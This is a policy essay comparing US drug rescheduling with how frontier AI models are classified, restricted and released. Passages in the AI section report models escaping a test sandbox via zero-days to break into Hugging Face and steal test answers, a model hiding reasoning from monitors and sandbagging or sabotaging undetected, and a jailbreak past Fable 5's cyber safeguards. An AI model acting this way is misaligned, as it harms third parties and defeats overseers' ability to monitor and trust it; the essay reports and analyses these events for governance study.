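These protections are easiest for large, established organisations to provide. An independent researcher can join Anthropic's programme at the Defense level but cannot get Red Team Access, which covers writing exploits, however good their record is. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the general reason that requirements rise with the level of access. Someone working alone would struggle to meet conditions such as using company-controlled devices. That difficulty justifies asking individuals for other assurances, but it is a weaker argument for giving them no route to Red Team Access.

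A small testing firm without an accreditation or a similar credential can still qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two testers with recognised certificates. A skilled one-person consultancy could not qualify by this route. OpenAI promises objective criteria, but they also favour established firms. It considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem," which is hard to measure and probably easier for a well-known security company to demonstrate.

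Large organisations also got access earlier, as Glasswing members could use Mythos directly for about six months before Anthropic opened applications more widely. Anthropic chose them because many people depend on their software. A patch to a common operating system protects a small clinic as well as a bank, but it does less for the clinic's own badly configured network. Anthropic's approach for smaller defenders is to build Mythos into security products that return only alerts or patches. These products could help far more organisations than direct access does, but customers can use the model only for tasks the vendor has chosen.

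Some foreign organisations cannot qualify because of where they are. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk of diversion and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, because a trustworthy company may have no lawful way to refuse its own government. But the same concern could apply to American companies, and the US government helps decide who gets Specialized Access. Anthropic is working with that government to admit more organisations, including some abroad. Until then, a European team that tests power grids may need US government cooperation to use the least restricted version of the model.

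## How drugs are moved between classes, and who objects

Congress can move a drug to another schedule by passing a law, and it doesn't have to make any of the usual findings. Otherwise the DEA normally decides, on the Attorney General's behalf. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21*, the process can begin on the government's own initiative, at the request of HHS, or with a petition from "any interested party," such as a doctor or a campaign group. It usually runs as follows:

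1. The DEA gathers data and asks HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation.
2. HHS recommends a schedule. The law gives it a "reasonable time" but no fixed deadline.
3. The DEA publishes a proposed rule and invites public comments.
4. People with a stake in the outcome can ask for a hearing, where an administrative law judge hears witnesses and recommends a decision.
5. The DEA issues a final rule based on the evidence in the record.
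6. Opponents can ask a federal appeals court to review the rule, normally within 30 days.

In *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which settles legal disputes between federal agencies, advised that HHS's scientific findings bind the DEA only until formal rulemaking begins. After that, it advised, the DEA must still give the findings "significant deference" and cannot reassess the science from scratch.

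The Regulatory Review's *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (2026) describes the opinion as favoring the DEA, while Balkinization's *Reading Tea Leaves on Marijuana* (2024) describes it as favoring HHS. Both are partly right. The DEA gained some freedom late in the process, but the office also found the DEA's test for accepted medical use too narrow, which mattered more for cannabis.

A REMS is easier to change, at least on paper, because the FDA doesn't have to hold a trial-like hearing. The manufacturer can propose a change at any time if it gives reasons. The FDA can require a change to keep a drug's benefits above its risks or to reduce the burden on the health system, and it can end a programme that is no longer necessary. Anyone else can file a citizen petition or sue in federal district court, although a plaintiff must show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court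 could remedy. The FDA can also stop enforcing a requirement before formally removing it, as it did with clozapine and mifepristone.

### Hydrocodone: from Schedule III to Schedule II

Hydrocodone is an opioid that American doctors usually prescribe in tablets with acetaminophen, such as Vicodin. In 1970 Congress put hydrocodone itself in Schedule II but these combination products in Schedule III. In 1999 a doctor petitioned the DEA to move them to Schedule II. The DEA asked HHS for an evaluation in 2004, and in 2008 HHS advised keeping them in Schedule III.

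The DEA sent HHS more data in 2009 and again asked it to consider moving hydrocodone combination products to Schedule II. It argued that people abused the combinations much as they abused oxycodone products, which were already in Schedule II. Deaths from prescription opioids rose about fourfold between 1999 and 2010. In 2012 the Senate voted to reschedule the combinations through legislation, but the final law only required the FDA to hold a public meeting on the question. At that meeting, in January 2013, the FDA's outside advisers voted 19 to 10 for Schedule II. HHS reversed its advice that December, and the DEA's rule took effect in October 2014.

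Of the 573 public comments on the proposal, 52% were in favor and 41% against. Opponents, including pharmacists and patients with chronic pain, argued that losing refills would mean more visits to the doctor. They also worried about nursing homes, where staff often obtained prescriptions by phone, and about states that did not let nurse practitioners prescribe Schedule II drugs. The DEA replied that doctors could still write several prescriptions at once, covering up to 90 days.

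That addressed only some of the objections. But the DEA had little reason to go further, because access to treatment is not one of the eight factors in the scheduling law. Prescriptions for the combinations fell after the change.

### Cannabis: a partial move to Schedule III

Campaigners first petitioned to move cannabis out of Schedule I in 1972. In 1988 the DEA's administrative law judge recommended moving it to Schedule II, but the agency's head rejected the advice, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 1994. The DEA turned down more petitions in 2016.

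By then, many states allowed medical cannabis, and nearly all do now, though federal law still did not recognise any medical use. In August 2023, after President Biden had ordered a review, HHS recommended moving cannabis to Schedule III. It asked whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience with the drug under state programmes, and whether there was "some credible scientific support" for at least one medical use (quoted in Office of Legal Counsel, 2024). The DEA's older test was much closer to the FDA's standard for approving a medicine.

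In May 2024 the Justice Department proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III. The Attorney General signed the notice, although the head of the DEA would usually have done so. According to the notice, the DEA had not yet decided which schedule was appropriate. The hearing on the proposal stalled in January 2025 after some supporters of the change accused the DEA of working against it.

President Trump pressed for the change in an executive order in December 2025. According to The FDA Law Blog (2026), he complained the following April that officials were "slow-walking" it. Days later, on April 23, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche moved part of the drug to Schedule III with immediate effect. He used a power to schedule drugs as international treaties require, which needs neither the usual findings nor a hearing.

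The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains that the order covers FDA-approved cannabis products and cannabis handled under a state medical licence. Other cannabis stays in Schedule I. As with GHB, the same substance can be in two schedules depending on who supplies it. Licensed businesses can take ordinary tax deductions, which federal law denies to businesses that traffic in Schedule I or II drugs. Patients can use a certificate issued under state rules instead of a normal prescription.

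Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order (*Petition for Review*, 2026). A drug-testing trade association and a pharmaceutical company also sued, but in September an appeals court refused to block the order while their case continued (Angell, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*, 2026). The testing industry has a safety argument but also a commercial interest, since federal workplace testing has focused on drugs in Schedules I and II.

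Cannabis businesses also complained about how the DEA applied the order. By the end of October the agency had approved more than 900 medical dispensaries, according to Zimmermann (2026) in *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*. But it rejected applicants in at least six states and Washington, D.C., as first reported by Angell (2026) in *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections*. In late November an appeals court stopped the DEA from enforcing new restrictions on companies that wanted to register (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules*).

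The proposal to move all cannabis to Schedule III was still pending. According to *Marijuana Rescheduling* (2026), by LeafLink, a company that serves the cannabis trade, the DEA argued for the change at a new hearing from June 29 to July 15. The agency had filed its final brief by November 9 (Angell, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*, 2026). Even if the proposal succeeds, recreational use will remain illegal under federal law.

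### Clozapine: the end of a REMS

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that other medicines have failed to control. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous loss of the white blood cells that fight infection. From the time it went on sale in the United States in 1990, patients could get it only if they had regular blood tests, usually every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and then every month for as long as treatment lasted.

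Clozapine's manufacturers kept separate patient registries until the FDA combined them into one REMS in 2015. Psychiatrists and patients' families argued that the paperwork discouraged doctors from prescribing the drug and that a missing form could interrupt treatment. Stopping clozapine suddenly can bring psychosis back. Critics also pointed out that severe neutropenia is most common in the first months of treatment, while the monitoring lasted for years.

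A failed upgrade strengthened their case. In November 2021 the programme moved to a new system, and doctors and pharmacists faced technical problems and long phone waits. Four days after the launch, the FDA announced that pharmacists could dispense clozapine without the system's authorization, and the agency never resumed full enforcement.

In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme's requirement to document blood tests was unnecessary for safe use. In February 2025 the FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part, and it formally ended the REMS that June. The label still warns of severe neutropenia and recommends blood tests, but pharmacists can now dispense the drug without a test result. The FDA thus returned responsibility for monitoring to doctors, judging that they would keep testing without a central system requiring it.

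### Mifepristone: pressure in both directions

Most abortions in the United States involve two drugs, mifepristone and misoprostol. When the FDA approved mifepristone in 2000, it required patients to get the drug in person from a clinician. It stopped enforcing that rule in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and removed it in 2023, so patients can now receive the pills by mail after an online appointment. The REMS still requires prescribers and pharmacies to be certified and patients to sign an agreement form.

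Many doctors and clinics want the FDA to drop these remaining requirements. They argue that serious complications are rare, that drugs with similar risks have no REMS, and that certification discourages doctors from offering the drug. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* describes a randomized trial that provides evidence against the agreement form, though not against certifying prescribers. Patients who had read and signed the form knew no more about medication abortion than patients who took the same survey before seeing the form.

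Abortion opponents want the in-person rule back. They argue that a clinician who sees the patient is more likely to notice an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and which mifepristone does not treat. In April 2025 the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, analyzed insurance claims and reported that almost 11% of patients had a serious complication. The rate in the clinical trials cited on the drug's label was below 0.5%. Critics objected that the report was not peer reviewed and counted events that were not complications. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered a new FDA review.

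Louisiana, which bans nearly all abortions, sued the FDA in October 2025 over its rules for the abortion pill mifepristone. According to JURIST's *Supreme Court preserves telehealth access to abortion pill mifepristone pending appeal* (2026), the state argued that the FDA had loosened the rules arbitrarily and that mailing the drug violated the Comstock Act, a nineteenth-century law. In April 2026 a district judge found that Louisiana would probably win, but left the rules in place while the FDA finished its review.

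Louisiana appealed, and on May 1 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi, restored the in-person rule nationwide. This barred prescribing by telehealth (Reed Smith, *Fifth Circuit stay reinstates nationwide in-person dispensing requirement*, 2026). The Supreme Court soon suspended the order temporarily, and on May 14 blocked it for the rest of the appeal. In *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana* (2026), Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that the drug's makers could not complain of losing profits from a "criminal enterprise." Justice Alito objected that the majority had given no reasons.

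The Trump administration has been reviewing the 2023 rules while defending the FDA's right to finish that review. KFF's *Supreme Court Leaves Mifepristone Access Unchanged* notes that the administration filed no brief at the Supreme Court. But Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail* reports that the FDA joined the manufacturers in warning the Fifth Circuit that restoring the in-person rule would "threaten chaos."

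Louisiana may lose its case without a ruling on the drug's safety. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge because the doctors and groups behind it lacked standing. In September 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel questioned whether Louisiana had standing either (Perrone, *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue*, 2026). A separate lawsuit seeks to overturn the drug's approval altogether. In August a judge paused that lawsuit until the FDA finishes its safety review (Common Dreams, *Court Lets US Abortion Pill Access Continue*, 2026).

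Other courts have questioned the restrictions that remain. In October 2025 a judge in Hawaii told the FDA to reconsider its 2023 decision, and in July 2026 a judge in Virginia did the same (AFP, *US court rules abortion pill restrictions 'unlawful'*, 2026). The FDA must now apply legal criteria it had not considered in earlier changes to this REMS, and compare mifepristone with certain other drugs of similar risk. It must therefore address, in the same review, petitions for tighter rules and court orders that could lead to looser ones.

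The FDA's *Federal Defendants' Status Report* (2026), filed in October, describes a safety study with about 100,000 women taking mifepristone and a similar number in a comparison group. The only comparison group it names is women who had surgical abortions. The agency expected results by mid-December 2026 and a report by March 2027, and will decide on the REMS after that. A study this large could detect fairly rare complications, but comparing the drug with surgery doesn't show whether an in-person visit makes the drug safer. For that, the FDA would need to compare patients who had a visit with similar patients who did not.

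### What drove the changes

New evidence of harm mattered most for hydrocodone, where HHS reversed its own advice as abuse and deaths mounted. For mifepristone, the two sides dispute whether there is any new harm. Evidence of blocked access mattered most for clozapine. It mattered less for hydrocodone, partly because scheduling law has no equivalent of the REMS rule against undue burdens.

Medical practice sometimes changed before the rules did. State medical programmes gave HHS its main reason to accept that cannabis had a medical use. Pharmacists had dispensed clozapine without authorization for more than three years, and patients had received mifepristone by mail for almost two, before the FDA made those changes official. Suspending a rule lets regulators see what happens without it, but this gives weaker evidence than a trial because other things change at the same time.

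At least three of the disputes involved political pressure, which didn't always favor the same side. Congress pushed for tighter control of hydrocodone, while Biden and Trump both wanted looser control of cannabis. Abortion politics affects nearly every step of the mifepristone dispute, so whatever the FDA decides in 2027, many people will doubt that it based its decision on the science.

Loosening rules took longer than tightening them in these four cases, mainly because of cannabis. The hydrocodone change, the only lasting move to stricter rules, took 15 years from petition to final rule. Cannabis took 54 years from the first petition to a partial change. For about 35 years, patients had to be in a registry to get clozapine, and for about 20 years they had to get mifepristone in person. But attempts to tighten rules can also take a long time. Opponents of mifepristone petitioned the FDA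 in 2002 to withdraw the drug's approval, and the agency didn't refuse until 2016.

The fastest changes, whether they loosened or tightened controls, bypassed the ordinary procedure. Blanche's treaty order reclassified medical cannabis immediately, and the FDA suspended clozapine's authorization checks within days of the failed upgrade. The Fifth Circuit restored the in-person rule for mifepristone with a single order, but the Supreme Court suspended that order almost as quickly.

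## How AI models are moved between classes, and who objects

Regulators move a drug to another schedule without any change in its chemistry, but AI developers rarely reclassify an existing model. More often they release a new model and put it in a higher class than the old one, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Restrictions can also change while a model is on sale, as they did for Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Developers can also rewrite the classes themselves, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Watchdog groups complained that OpenAI was too slow to apply its own rules, while in Fable 5's case the developer complained.

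### GPT-5.3-Codex and the duties of a High model

In early February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model reached the threshold and was acting as a precaution. The changes for users, described in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, were fairly modest. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used classifiers to send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

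OpenAI's framework also called for protections against the model itself, such as ways to detect deception or sabotage of research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these protections. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

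Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. It also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its Safety Advisory Group.

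OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards against misuse even though it could not show that the model was High in cybersecurity, but left off the extra safeguards for long-range autonomy, which it could not measure directly. The framework may have allowed this, but precaution protects people less if the developer can choose which uncertainties to apply it to.

### From the Hugging Face breach to Critical

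The argument resumed in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a closed test environment. They reached the internet through a zero-day flaw and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026), several experts argued that the models' behavior appeared to meet OpenAI's description of Critical. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, noted that the models had worked by themselves over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits. He also revived the February complaint, arguing that models that could do this clearly had long-range autonomy.

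Johnston granted that the threshold left room for dispute, because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI promised a technical report but did not answer Nolan's questions about the models' class. It later confirmed that it had assessed Sol as High. It also described Astra, which had no part in the breach, as the first model it had designated Critical, so the unreleased model had not been designated Critical either.

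After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI decided on August 6 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, strengthened the encryption of the weights, and began monitoring every task in which the model acted as an agent, including during training.

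In the monitoring that OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

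By September 1, OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm the designation:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra took control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens. Along the way it found and used two zero-day flaws.
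- In a test led by experts, Astra attacked a well-defended browser. It built an attack that began when the browser opened a file and ended with Astra running commands on the computer outside the browser's sandbox.
- In a well-defended operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

OpenAI's findings on Astra match the threshold more closely than Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 matched Tier 2, because Astra found new flaws in hardened software. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and to work without human intervention, while OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system, and experts led the assessments. Given the remaining doubt, OpenAI chose the stricter class.

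Astra went on sale on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI trained it to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI also monitored customers' tasks for unauthorized actions by the model and could stop them. It warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

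In a test based on the Hugging Face breach, Sol tried to get into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It had more control over its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being caught. Although the testers deliberately provoked this behavior, it weakens one of the main safeguards OpenAI had added for a Critical model.

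It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development at Critical. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped some training for two weeks and continued smaller work under tighter controls. It restarted a large training run on August 28, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. The rule applies only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards and security standards, so OpenAI can argue that work could continue wherever its new standards were in place.

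### Fable 5: withdrawn and restored

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested the model beforehand and approved its release. On June 12, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to withhold Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

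The letter did not explain the danger in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's main reply, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic tried the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including ones from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and all of them could reproduce it. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, an older version of Anthropic's smallest model, could do so. Many weaker models could also find the same flaws.

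This is a strong answer to the particular finding, because withdrawing Fable 5 does not keep the code from anyone if a small, cheap model can also write it. It is less convincing about what else the jailbreak might have unlocked. On that point, Anthropic reported that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos-class models, and that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also argued that nobody can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so withdrawing models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

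Anthropic still conceded on the safeguard, training a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The government withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, after evaluating what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day.

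Fable 5's measured capability did not change during those three weeks. Programmers got more false positives because of a finding that Anthropic considered harmless, and the company had little choice if it wanted its product back.

Critics also questioned the government's legal authority. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. One rule Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. It is also doubtful that answering a question exports a model, because the user never receives the weights. Commerce could reply that someone who collects enough answers can train a copy, but the essay points out that the export rules normally disregard such indirect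 routes to a technology.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the order's breadth unprecedented, because Commerce had mostly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. On June 18, members of Congress asked for an explanation in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

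Some critics doubted that the jailbreak was the real reason. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the view that the administration was punishing Anthropic for trying to limit military uses of Claude. Both models returned quickly after a technical fix, which suggests that the security concern was at least partly genuine. But the government gave so few reasons that outsiders could not easily tell whether the decision was about safety or politics.

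### A scale for jailbreaks

Developers and officials had no agreed way to rate how serious the Amazon finding was. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from 0 (information only) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

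| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can do the same | It gives expert-level help or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | A single flaw | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
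| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow technique exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the problem. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets a 0 and the scoring stops.

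Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The Amazon finding, by Anthropic's account of it, would probably have scored 0 or close to it. The scale therefore turns Anthropic's defence into a general rule, and the company drafted it just after losing its best product for nearly three weeks. The rule is still sensible, since it follows from the idea of uplift and would apply equally to a rival's model. OpenAI was also working with industry partners on a common rating system. A larger problem is that the scale measures severity but does not specify what a government should do at each level. Officials and companies could agree that a jailbreak was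 a 2 and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

### Anthropic rewrites its classes

Anthropic published eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Some of the earlier revisions loosened rules that had proved inconvenient. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval between tests to six months. It argued, plausibly, that longer intervals would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 Standard, it narrowed the standard's security requirements to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

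The biggest change was version 3.0, on February 24, 2026, which Anthropic wrote partly because the thresholds were ambiguous. The old policy required Anthropic, if a model could automate much of AI research, to publish a case that the model was not pursuing dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but wrote two weeks before the policy change that ruling out this level of capability was getting harder and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like." It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

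Version 3.0 extended that approach. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models together, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps that set goals for its safety work. The reports reduce the incentive to argue that a model is just below a threshold, because Anthropic has to describe the risk either way.

The rewrite can also be read as a weaker commitment, because the earlier policy made certain protections a condition of going ahead, whereas a report on a risk does not oblige anyone to stop.

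In April, after questions from readers, Anthropic added a sentence to version 3.1 of its policy confirming that it could still pause development even when the policy did not require it. The company did pause general releases of new frontier models in November. But without a requirement, it will pause only if its leaders want to, and a commitment is most useful when they don't, for instance because a competitor is about to overtake them.

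But a commitment tied to an ambiguous threshold may not constrain a company much either. OpenAI kept its rule about halting at Critical, but people still disagreed about which of its models were Critical and what counted as a halt.

In version 3.1, Anthropic also clarified its threshold for automated research, which involved AI doubling the rate of progress. Readers could take that to mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. Researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the pace of AI improvement, since they might still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic chose the first meaning. Version 3.2, later in April, gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic's mission and helps choose its board. The trust can now request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers.

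Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on May 26, two weeks before Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out. Anthropic said the revision would better match the threat it had in mind. When Anthropic reports that one model after another is below the threshold, readers have to check whether the threshold has changed. They can do this because Anthropic publishes each version, usually with a marked-up copy showing the changes.

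### What state and European law add

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. The state does not set the thresholds. Johnston said the minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Nolan).

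The law made the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute more serious, because a company that breaks its own plan can face penalties, potentially in the millions of dollars. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

A law like this may also encourage companies to make fewer promises in their official plans. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as its official plan under the California law. In some ways the governance framework covers more. It applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths. It also includes manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. Its top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level.

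In the section on safety mitigations, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model while its remaining risk is unacceptable, but that section has no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's rule about halting development. If only the governance framework is binding, OpenAI could perhaps break that stricter rule without breaking this part of the law, although a misleading statement about the rule might still be illegal.

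Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to have a safety policy, and a Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. The governance framework also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's policy under the Code. In it, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers each model's risk acceptable and what conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Such a record could help with reclassification by giving the company a written reason to re-examine a model already on sale, though it would help outsiders more if they could read it.

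### Licensing in practice

No federal law sets out how to classify AI models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary arrangement instead. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency were to develop tests of models' cyber abilities and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The government can review such a model for up to 30 days before release.

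The Next Web reports that the tests and that threshold are classified, and that officials share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate." The rest of the framework is unclassified, but the White House has not published it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the version finished in August covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term.

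The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that it has led to a de facto licensing system anyway (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New...*). He makes the case more fully in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Fable directive came ten days after the order. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news." The administration cleared a broad release on about July 8. Conner thinks no company could treat such a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

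The complaint comes from the right as well as from the administration's usual opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also describes the arrangement as involuntary approval before release. Anthropic's conduct gives the complaint some further support. When Fable 5 returned, the company promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards.

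"Licensing" describes the treatment of the most capable closed American models fairly well, though the only evidence is one order and one request. Companies may also cooperate out of self-interest, which Just Security says is often why industries accept voluntary rules. A government test before release might protect a developer from another sudden withdrawal, though it did not protect Fable 5 if the *Miami Herald*'s source is right that the government had already approved the model.

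Other critics think the government should go further. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested in the spring that the government vet new models "just like an FDA drug." Another article in Just Security argues that the classified tests are a sound basis for such a system, but that participation should not have been left voluntary. These critics and Conner disagree about how much power the administration should have, but they all want Congress to write the rules.

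### Compared with drug rescheduling

The FDA comparison is about approving a new product. Moving a product between classes raises different questions, including who may request a change, what evidence the decision requires, and where people can appeal.

| | Drug scheduling | Classification by an AI developer | The Fable 5 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The DEA, HHS or anyone with an interest, by petition | The developer | The Commerce Department |
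| Evidence | A scientific evaluation, public comments and, if requested, a hearing | Tests that the developer chooses and mostly publishes in summary | A private letter with no detailed reasons |
| Appeal | A federal appeals court | None for customers or the public | Talks with the department, or a lawsuit |

People outside an AI company can influence its decisions, but nobody can file a petition that obliges it to reconsider a model's class and defend its answer. Anthropic accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks through a public programme, and its employees can report suspected breaches of its scaling policy. Watchdogs can complain to California's Attorney General. The doctor who petitioned to move hydrocodone products to a stricter schedule waited 15 years, but the DEA eventually had to answer the objections in public. OpenAI, by contrast, could decline to tell a reporter whether the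 models in the Hugging Face breach were Critical.

Some secrecy about the evidence is reasonable. A full account of how a model breaks into a browser would help criminals, and developers who knew a test's contents could train their models to do well or badly on it. These reasons don't explain why the government won't publish its framework, which contains neither the tests nor the threshold.

Appeals are the weakest part of the AI process. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the Fable directive on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic got the controls lifted by negotiating and changing a classifier, but no independent body existed to decide whether the change was necessary. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical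 facts." The Center for American Progress asks for mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a power for Congress to overturn decisions.

Ordinary drug scheduling is far too slow to work for AI models. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning about the model, and Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. At that pace, a model could easily be replaced before a hearing on its class ended.

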